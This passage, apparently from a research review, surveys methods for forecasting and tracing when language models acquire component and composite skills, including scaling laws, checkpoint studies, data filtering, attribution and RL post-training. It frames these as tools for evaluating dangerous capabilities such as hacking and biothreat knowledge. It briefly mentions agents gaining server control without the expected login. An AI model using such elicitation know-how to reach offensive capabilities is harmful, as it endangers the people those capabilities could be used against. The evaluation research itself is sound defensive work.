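General ability makes prerequisites harder to find, but it is useful for forecasting. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, mainly compute (the number of calculations performed in training). To fit one, researchers normally need a family of models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to combine many families, using 77 public base models from 21 families and a set of standard tests. One component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance in the scores, and three together explained about 97 percent.

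Their method connects three quantities: compute, a few capability scores and performance on a complex task.

- A model's capability scores are weighted sums of its results on the standard tests.
- Within a family, each capability score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.
- Across all families, the capability scores predict success on the complex task through an S-shaped curve.

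With a single capability score *S*, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bS*))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. If *a* is −3 and *b* is 2, equal steps in capability have very unequal effects:

| Capability score | Success on the complex task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

An evaluator who has seen only models with scores of 0 and 1 can fit the curve and predict the 73 percent. But if every model so far has failed every attempt, the evaluator has almost nothing to fit. An all-or-nothing score on a 32-step attack would leave the evaluator in that position for several generations of models.

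Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and checked its predictions on stronger ones. The curve predicted performance well on several tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. Some predictions they published in advance were also accurate for models released later, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On two tests of agents, they predicted GPT-4's results from models no stronger than GPT-3.5. The agent results are encouraging but narrow evidence, since one test had two held-out models and the other had only GPT-4.

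Scores on a programming test had a large weight in the agent predictions. This shows that programming is a good predictor, but not that it is a precursor in the strict sense. The weight would be just as large if agents didn't need to program at all, as long as the developers who trained their models heavily on code also trained them to act as agents.

### Skill gains within a model family

*Sloth* models the skills themselves as products of training. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, assume that a few latent skills determine all test scores, and that each skill depends on a model's size *s* (its number of parameters) and the number of training tokens *t*:

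skill = *α* + *β*₁ log *s* + *β*₂ log *t* + *β*₃ (log *s*)(log *t*)

All families share the same *β* values, but each has its own *α*, which measures how efficiently it turns size and data into that skill. One small model is therefore enough to estimate a family's *α* and predict that skill in the family's larger models.

Polo and colleagues found three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended on both size and data. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of following instructions, raised instruction following in every family they plotted but had no consistent effect on reasoning. To predict how a model that nobody has trained yet will score on a complex task, they fit a second curve from the skills to scores on that task, then apply it to the model's estimated skills. This method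 predicted the coding scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with decent accuracy, mostly from the reasoning skill.

The formula offers a baseline for lineage analysis. Suppose it predicts that a new model in a family will be 1.2 standard deviations above average in reasoning, and the model turns out to be 1.9 above. Size and the amount of data don't account for the extra 0.7, so the developer probably changed something else. An evaluator can't use the formula to identify that change, because *α* combines data quality, post-training and everything else specific to the family. The formula also requires each model's size and token count, which developers of closed frontier models usually don't publish. The skills also depend somewhat on how many are allowed. When Polo and colleagues allowed four instead of three, their interpretation of instruction following no longer held.

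### How forecasts of agents have done

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided the problem of secret training details by using release dates to make predictions. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict the first principal component of its scores, then used that component to predict its score on a particular test. The method's typical error for frontier models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the test score directly from the date.

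For their actual forecasts, they replaced the principal component with Chatbot Arena ratings. These are available for almost all frontier models, and the typical error was only slightly larger, at 9.5 points. The forecasts were for January 2026:

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% |

The Cybench forecast was probably too low, given the score of more than 80 percent in *CT0*. The comparison is loose, because that score allows three attempts and isn't specifically for January. But Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, since their method ignores the growing amount of computation models use while working on a task. They also noted that little effort had gone into improving scaffolds for Cybench, so a forecast based on past scores would be too low if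 that effort later increased.

The two columns also show how much a forecast depends on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one. The forecasts don't include component skills, so even an accurate one gives evaluators a date to prepare for without indicating which skill to test.

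### Searching for causal order

To claim that one skill comes before another, an evaluator needs evidence closer to that of an experiment. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, looked for such evidence in the many models that people have fine-tuned from the same base models. Two models with the same base share the first stage of training, so the differences between them come from what happened afterwards.

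Suppose that skill A helps to produce skill B. Fine-tuning that improves A should then improve B as well, whereas fine-tuning aimed at B should leave A alone. With enough fine-tuned models, this asymmetry should be visible in the scores, even if nobody recorded what each model was trained on. Jin and colleagues call their method for finding it Hierarchical Component Analysis. It makes these assumptions:

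- Each test score is a weighted sum of a few latent skills, with the same weights for every base model.
- Among models with the same base, each skill is a weighted sum of the skills before it, plus a change of its own. The order of the skills has no loops and is the same for every base, though the strength of each link can vary.
- The separate changes are at least nearly independent of one another, and they don't follow a bell curve. With bell-shaped changes, many different explanations would fit the scores equally well.

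For each base model separately, Jin and colleagues first split the scores into independent changes. They then tried every possible ordering of these changes. For each ordering, they looked for a single set of skill definitions, shared by all the bases, in which the first skill depends only on the first change, the second skill only on the first two, and so on. They kept the ordering that came closest to satisfying the assumptions.

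The data came from a public leaderboard with six tests, where Jin and colleagues could identify the base of 3,360 models. The best ordering had general problem-solving first, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics. To check the link between the last two, they fine-tuned four base models on roughly 500 examples of following instructions and measured both skills:

| Base model | Instruction following | Advanced mathematics |
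|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

The two Qwen models improved at mathematics, as the ordering predicts. Llama-3-8B did not, although it was one of the four base models Jin and colleagues used to derive the ordering. Gemma-2-9B's result shows that the link isn't universal, but it doesn't count against the ordering because Gemma-2-9B was not one of those four models.

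Jin and colleagues warn that some of Qwen's gain on the mathematics test may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematics, because the test requires answers in a particular format. Instruction following might then be a prerequisite for passing the test but not for doing the mathematics. An evaluator studying hacking would face the same ambiguity if a model had to report its results in a fixed format.

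The earlier link, from general problem-solving to instruction following, is weaker. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the link between instruction following and mathematics remained, but the first skill became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

Several of the assumptions fail for frontier systems or can't be checked. The method needs many models that share a known base. The leaderboard had 332 descendants of Qwen2.5-14B alone, but developers of closed models release only a few versions of each and often don't disclose whether two of them share a base. The assumption that scores depend on skills in the same way for every base failed even among small open-weight models. Of the eight most common bases on the leaderboard, only five had similar patterns, and the ordering fitted well for only four.

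Treating scores as weighted sums is also unrealistic for a long attack, where a model's chance of finishing is closer to the product of its success rates on the steps. Finally, the separate changes are unlikely to be independent in a frontier model. If a developer trains a model on coding, planning and tool use in the same run, all three improve together, and we can't tell from their scores which one the others needed.

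## Watching skills appear during the training of open models

A researcher can find out which skill came first by running the same tests on a series of checkpoints from one model. The scores of finished models rarely reveal this. The architecture is the same at every checkpoint, and if the developer has also published the training text, the researcher knows what the model was learning from. The researcher can also resume training from a checkpoint with changed text and see what the model then fails to learn.

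Few developers publish enough for outsiders to watch skills appear during training. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, releases the weights, checkpoints and training text of its OLMo models, and the research group EleutherAI did the same for an older series called Pythia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, says such releases have made it possible to study how behaviours form. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites a finding that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will have memorised by the end of training.

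Checkpoints don't solve the problem of easier tests, because nearly every score rises during training. As with finished models, it is easier to refute a supposed precursor than to establish one.

### The implicit curriculum study

The broadest study of the order in which skills appear is *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026). They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word, naming a country's capital or doing arithmetic. They then chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks, so they knew the components of each one. For example, a model might have to change "run" to "running" and then put it in capitals.

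They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, taken from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and dated each skill to the first checkpoint that got at least 80 percent of the answers right. The text describes nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, but the main results table adds a Pythia model with 2.8 billion, for a total of ten models and 45 pairs.

For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both learned the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, even though they were trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and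 code.

Some of this agreement may come from tasks the models never learned. Liu and colleagues ranked all of a model's unlearned tasks as tied for last, so the rankings of two models that fail the same tasks automatically match on those tasks. If two models failed the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the correlation between their rankings would still be about 0.34. With 30 shared failures, it would be 0.69. A correlation calculated only from tasks both models learned would be better evidence of a common order.

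The agreement also depends on how researchers define the moment a skill appears. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare four definitions across nine models:

| A skill appears when accuracy first reaches | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
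| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The last two definitions give dates that mean different things for different models. A weak model whose best score on a translation task is 10 percent gets its date when it reaches half of that, 5 percent, perhaps very early in training, although it can't translate. A strong model whose best score is 96 percent gets its date at 48 percent. Liu and colleagues give roughly this explanation. The relative definitions also give a date to tasks that a model never does well, which removes some of the automatic agreement between models about which tasks come last.

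A fixed threshold is the right choice for lineage analysis, because the aim is to find out whether a model could perform the task at all. But an evaluator should check that the order in which skills appear stays the same when the threshold changes, as it largely does here between 50 and 80 percent.

### When the whole came before its parts

Liu and colleagues counted 76 cases in which they could compare a composite with its components, though it isn't clear how 38 composite tasks produced that number. In 54 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 it appeared before both.

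The figure of 54 is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks. "No earlier" includes ties, and a composite that never appeared also counts as coming after its components. Twelve of the composite tasks require reversed text, which the models usually never managed. Under the product rule, a composite would also tend to appear later than its components even if combining them took no extra skill. If two steps succeed independently and at equal rates, each must reach 89 percent before the composite reaches 80.

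By the same arithmetic, the other 22 cases should be impossible. A model that really has to perform both steps can't succeed at the composite more often than at either step. All three composites that preceded both of their components involve finding a first letter. Liu and colleagues don't explain why, but their examples suggest some possible causes:

- The separate test may be harder than the step. The first-letter test uses whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words.
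- The composite may have a shortcut. One task asks for the first letter of a Spanish translation. "Hello" and "hola" start with the same letter, so a model that copies the first letter is right without translating anything.
- The dates are imprecise. On a test with 20 questions, as a few of these have, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent will often score 9 points higher or lower by chance. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would also be 50 billion tokens apart.

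A model can also show a dangerous capability while failing a test of one of its component skills, either because the test is bad or because the model found another route. Palisade's agents, for example, gained control of a server without the expected login. An evaluator who sees such an inversion should check for both explanations before concluding that the model combined skills it didn't have.

### Predicting a composite from other tasks

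Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using that task's scores. They represented every task by a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity just before it gives a correct answer. They then predicted the composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. They did this for the 26 composites that remained after they dropped those whose scores barely changed.

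With all the other tasks available, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average. With only the simple tasks, the average error rose to 24 points, and it rose for all nine models. The predicted curves still had roughly the right shape. The average R², which here measures how well the ups and downs match, fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, and for two models it rose. Simple tasks were therefore fairly good at predicting when a composite would improve, but poor at predicting how accurate the model would become.

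Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their components don't capture. This fits the other evidence that combining skills can be a separate bottleneck, although some of the added error may come from having fewer tasks to learn from. The method is of limited use as an early warning because it needs questions that the model already answers correctly, so it can't forecast a skill that no available checkpoint has.

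### Changing what the model learns from

Researchers can test whether one skill depends on another by changing what a model is trained on. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), Chen and colleagues called skill A a prerequisite of skill B if a model needs less training to learn B when it also learns A. For example, a model might need 10,000 examples of B alone, but only 7,000 examples in total from a mixture of A and B. Chen and colleagues found such pairs in both artificial and real data.

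This is weaker than a strict precursor, because the model can still learn B without A. A strict test would prevent the model from learning A and check whether it ever learns B.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test. They trained small models from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding. The test problems reversed that order, for example by adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the 200 test problems, while the main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all of them after a third of its training.

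Lee and colleagues then went back to a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued its training with one kind of text missing. They ran each version three times:

| Text removed | Test problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Procedures explained in words | 144 |
| Procedures written as code | 139 |
| Single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

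Worked examples look like a strict precursor, but they also have the same layout as the test. Without them, the model could no longer solve even the 17 problems it had started with, so it may have lost the answer format as well as, or instead of, the arithmetic. After the single operations were removed, the model solved only 22 fewer problems than after random removal, probably because it could still learn to add and multiply from the other texts. A skill can survive the removal of one of its sources, so an experimenter should test afterwards whether the component has gone.

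Removing text also changes the proportions of what remains. When Lee and colleagues removed some of the web text, the score rose by 15 problems, but arithmetic's share of the training text also rose, from 50 to 57 percent. Comparison with random removal doesn't correct for this.

In a separate experiment, they trained one smaller model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 of the test problems, and the other solved 26. Code evidently helped, which makes it a prerequisite in Chen and colleagues' sense, but it wasn't indispensable, since the main model had started on web text and arithmetic together.

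A model that has all the component skills may still need examples of how to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve each part of a chained problem, but reinforcement learning on whole chains helped only if the model's earlier training had included some short chains.

Among removal experiments, those in biology come closest to a dangerous capability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. It used a list of terms to select suspect documents and a trained classifier to judge them. It reports that filtering keeps models from acquiring the targeted knowledge. It measured knowledge, however, so the result doesn't show how losing one component affects a long task that also needs planning and other skills.

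The effect of filtering training data may depend on model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the larger models lost more of the targeted ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats whether this also holds for models trained on biological data as an open question. That study also measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost capability by fine-tuning. This measure would also be useful in a lineage analysis, because a capability that returns after very little training was probably missing only a small part.

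### Following features inside the model

Test scores show when a skill becomes visible, but the skill may have been developing for some time before that. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier signs in the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something particular in the text. They trained a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity of many checkpoints with one shared list of features. The crosscoder gives each feature a strength at each checkpoint, and a strength near zero means the feature is absent there.

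Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features that weren't present from the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

The clearest sequence involved two well-understood types of feature. Previous-token features, which respond to the token just before the current one, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a token has occurred before and help predict the token that followed it last time, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research had found that the induction mechanism depends on the previous-token mechanism, so the order of appearance agrees with separate evidence about how the model works, which makes a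 much stronger case for a precursor than order alone.

The pattern was noisier for features in general. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. But the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in timing.

In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit and colleagues found that features kept changing even after accuracy had levelled off. Features that first detected particular word fragments later came to represent whole grammatical groups. Two checkpoints with the same score may therefore differ in how they produce it.

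The parts of the model that perform a task can change too. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied how OLMo-7B recalls facts, such as the capital of a country, at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model. They tracked attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Only about a fifth of the heads that were specific to particular answers in either the finished model or the last checkpoint before it were specific in both. The heads had plenty of time to change, since that checkpoint had seen 838 billion tokens and the finished model about 2.7 trillion. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude that a checkpoint lacks a skill just because the heads that perform it in another checkpoint do something else.

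### Tracing a skill back to its training text

Training-data attribution starts from a skill and looks for the text that taught it. The common approach has three steps:

1. For each document, calculate how training on it would change the model's parameters.
2. Calculate which change would make the model more likely to answer a test question correctly.
3. Compare the two. If they point in similar directions, the document gets a positive score, and if they point in opposite directions, a negative one.

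In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied this question in OLMo3-7B. They sampled 5.7 million of the roughly 1.26 billion documents in its training text. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged scores within 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They compared four multiple-choice tests covering reasoning and knowledge in social and scientific subjects.

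Social reasoning's pattern across the 576 categories had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other test, while the other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The pattern for social science knowledge was closer to that for science reasoning than to that for social reasoning. Social reasoning drew more on literature and on conversational formats such as customer support, while the other tests drew more on documentation.

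To check whether these documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is extra training designed to make a model forget chosen text. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, they had the model forget either the 200 most influential documents on a topic or 1,000 random ones on the same topic. The final results are in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026):

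| Test | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting the influential documents |
|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 points |
| Science knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 points |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 points |

Attribution clearly passed the check on only one of the four tests, social reasoning. The effect there is small but clear, especially since the random sets were five times as large. The two knowledge results are too close to zero to mean much. For science reasoning, the random documents did slightly more damage than the supposedly influential ones.

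In small models, an attribution method's predictions quickly became less accurate over longer stretches of training. In the arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues removed text, retrained the model and compared the result with the method's prediction. The typical correlation between the two was at least 0.86 over 100 training steps but about 0.2 over a full run, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few retrained models. The ranking of individual blocks of text in one run also barely predicted the ranking in another, although the same broad kinds of text remained important.

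Lee and colleagues found that a simple method based on a single checkpoint did no better than chance. They couldn't afford to test the more elaborate method that Matlin and colleagues had used. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) checked its method by retraining Pythia models, but didn't do so for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters because retraining larger models is expensive.

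Attribution can also track the wrong property of a text. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the similarity these methods measure depends on the format of the answer rather than on the task. Similarity was high between different tasks with the same kind of answer, and near zero between versions of the same task with different kinds of answer. Format can't easily explain the differences between the four tests of OLMo3-7B, because all four are multiple-choice. But it would be a serious problem for an evaluator who wanted to know whether a model learned to hack from textbooks, code or forum discussions, since those differ in form as well as content.

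*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard keyword search beats the methods described above on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. For fine-tuning data, the forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the examples flagged as causes of a broad behaviour often changed that behaviour less than removing random examples. Attribution scores can suggest which kinds of text to remove in an experiment, but they are too unreliable to replace it.

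### How much carries over to frontier agents

The rough order in which models learn simple skills may well hold in larger models, since it held across four model families and different training texts. But the agreement weakened as the difference in model size grew. The lowest of the 45 correlations, 0.64, was between the smallest model and the largest, and frontier models are probably much larger still. Also, a common order for copying, translation and arithmetic doesn't imply a common order for the skills used in hacking.

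The composite tasks are also very different from a network attack. They have two or three steps, and the answer is usually a single word or letter. An agent on a 32-step cyber range has to keep notes, choose among tools and recover from its own mistakes, and none of the tasks measures these skills. Much of what agents can do may also come from post-training, and these checkpoints all predate it. Open models of this size would probably fail the whole attack at every checkpoint, so a researcher could use them to find when some of the component skills appear, but not when the composite skill does.

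The method should carry over to frontier models better than the findings. A frontier developer can test its own checkpoints on each component skill, supply the missing steps in hand-off tests and see when the model first completes the whole task. This takes much less compute than attribution, which took about 37,000 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3-7B. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) says that tracing capabilities through a whole training set has so far happened mostly inside large labs that keep their data and checkpoints private. These labs could publish component scores for a few checkpoints without releasing the checkpoints, so that outsiders would at least know the order in which the skills appeared.

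The inversions are a good reason to test for the dangerous composite before a model has passed every component test, even though waiting would save money. In 22 of the 76 cases (29 percent), waiting would have delayed the test until after the composite had appeared, even though the researchers had chosen the components of those tasks themselves. For hacking or self-replication, where the list of components is partly guesswork, a developer who waited could easily miss more.

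## Deciding whether post-training added a skill or exposed one

The checkpoints in those experiments all came from the first stage of training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, credit post-training with many of the largest gains in capability. Suppose a base model fails every attempt at a simulated network attack, but succeeds in half of them after reinforcement learning. The base model may have lacked a skill, had the whole capability but shown it too rarely for the evaluator to notice, or had every component skill but been unable to combine them.

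Whether post-training added a skill or exposed one affects how the capability is traced through earlier models. If the base model already showed the capability, but only rarely, more attempts or a little training might bring it out of earlier base models too. If the base model had the component skills but didn't combine them, a developer can try to teach an earlier model to combine them by training it on whole tasks. If the base model lacked a component skill, older models are further from the capability.

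Most research on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

### Estimating pass@k

To find rare successes, researchers give the base model many attempts and calculate pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual estimator. The evaluator makes *n* attempts at a problem, counts *c* successes, and calculates

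pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 3, 56 of the 120 possible choices contain only failures, so pass@3 is 53 percent. The evaluator then averages the results over all problems. *CodeGen* (2022) warns that direct calculation is numerically unstable, so it is safer to use the published code.

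A base model that succeeds once in 100 tries scores 1 percent at *k* = 1. If 1 percent is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, its expected score at *k* = 256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent.

The estimator can't produce that 92 percent from 100 attempts, because *k* can't be larger than *n*. One success in 100 is also compatible with true rates from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, which would put pass@256 anywhere from 6 to nearly 100 percent. An evaluator who wants pass@256 needs at least 256 attempts per problem, and preferably many more. Using the observed rate in the simpler formula also underestimates pass@256 on average. For 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives 92 percent and the estimator gives 95.

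Averaging over problems can also hide how a model's successes are distributed. A model that solves every problem 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent, and so does a model that always solves 1 percent of the problems and never the rest. At *k* = 256, the first model scores 92 percent, while the second still scores 1 percent.

### When pass@k misleads

A model can answer correctly by guessing, especially over many attempts. On a four-option question, ten random guesses have a 94 percent chance of including the right answer. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, yet 1,024 random guesses still have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing when they compare answers to the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. If accuracy on four-option questions rises from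 40 to 70 percent, luck accounts for 6 percentage points of the wrong-to-right changes by their formula. They add that the remaining gains often reflect better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using problems that their models solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 on the harder AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case. Luck explains few of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. Programming tests are safer, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

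Finally, pass@k counts a success even if nobody could have picked out the right attempt. This suits Yue and colleagues, who wanted to measure the limits of what a model can do rather than how useful it is. Whether an attacker could pick out the right attempt depends on the task. A working exploit is easy to recognise, but a wrong laboratory protocol may look just like a right one. Failed attempts can also alert defenders. A high pass@256 is therefore evidence that the base model had the skill, but weak evidence that anyone could have used it.

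### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, mostly using models that other groups had released. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The starting models for programming and questions about images had already gone through some post-training.

The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

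On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained version could. It also assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, meaning it was already likely to write them. However, Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, consistently raised pass@k well above the base model's. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning made existing solutions more frequent, while distillation could add new ones. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

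*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses at large *k* to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach and can drop others that sometimes worked. A released model may therefore fail at something its base model could do, and an evaluator who tests only released models may conclude that a skill appeared later than it did.

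### Training on combinations

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model did not solve even with extensive sampling, as summarised by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*.

Another reply was that the training had given models no reason to learn anything new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters. Each function had a meaningless name, such as "func_16", so the model couldn't have learned from ordinary text what that function did.

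Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They let the model see the definitions while it produced worked solutions, then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they showed it only the functions' names and rewarded it for producing the right final string. They then tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage.

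| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model in the first row clearly had the component skills but not the combined skill. It applied single functions with about 90 percent accuracy, so the product rule predicts 81 percent for pairs and 73 percent for triples. Reinforcement learning on pairs also taught the model something it could use on longer chains. Accuracy on four functions rose from 1 to about 15 percent when the training included pairs.

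The pass@k results explain part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as the base models had in Yue and colleagues' work. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide this widening lead on the hard ones.

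The model's failures support the same conclusion. On three-function problems, the starting model analysed a single function instead of the combination more than half the time. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, that error disappeared, and the most common failure was misapplying one of the functions.

The new ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that already had the basic Countdown skills improved from about 17 to 35 percent on three-number problems after reinforcement learning on string functions, some of them combined. A model without those skills failed completely. An evaluator who finds that a model has learned to combine skills in one field should therefore retest it in other fields where it already has the component skills.

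*OMEGA* (2025) reported that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 percent on separate mathematics skills but mostly failed problems that needed two of them. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training included no combined problems, and their own model failed in the same way when it was trained only on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills was less useful for combined tasks.

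### Where the dispute stood in 2026

By late 2026, the experiments mostly supported the view that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Researchers still disagreed about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond those abilities.

*Select and Improve* gives reason for caution about concluding that post-training added a skill. In its experiments, a small model learned two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, working forward or backward, and initially chose between them at random. Through reinforcement learning, it learned which method suited which puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95 percent. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent, and no new method appeared. The first model had learned to choose between two skills it already had, although its scores alone might suggest that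 it had gained a new one.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found that post-training added more new ability. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. Before this second stage, the model solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

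Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check each step of a solution. The trained model had learned to merge several rules into one valid step. These merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter run would have missed much of the change, which fits the argument of *ProRL*. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

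But the hard problems were hard because the rule-by-rule solution didn't fit within the model's 256-token limit. The starting model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. The trained model had a new, shorter combination of steps that the starting model could already perform.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measured how often a model already solved the whole task, and how well it performed each part, before reinforcement learning. The task was to transform a five-digit string in two to four steps, each of which either moved the first digit to the end or added three to the first digit. Qu prepared several versions of three small models and gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt success on 150 test problems before and after this training.

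| What the model had learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
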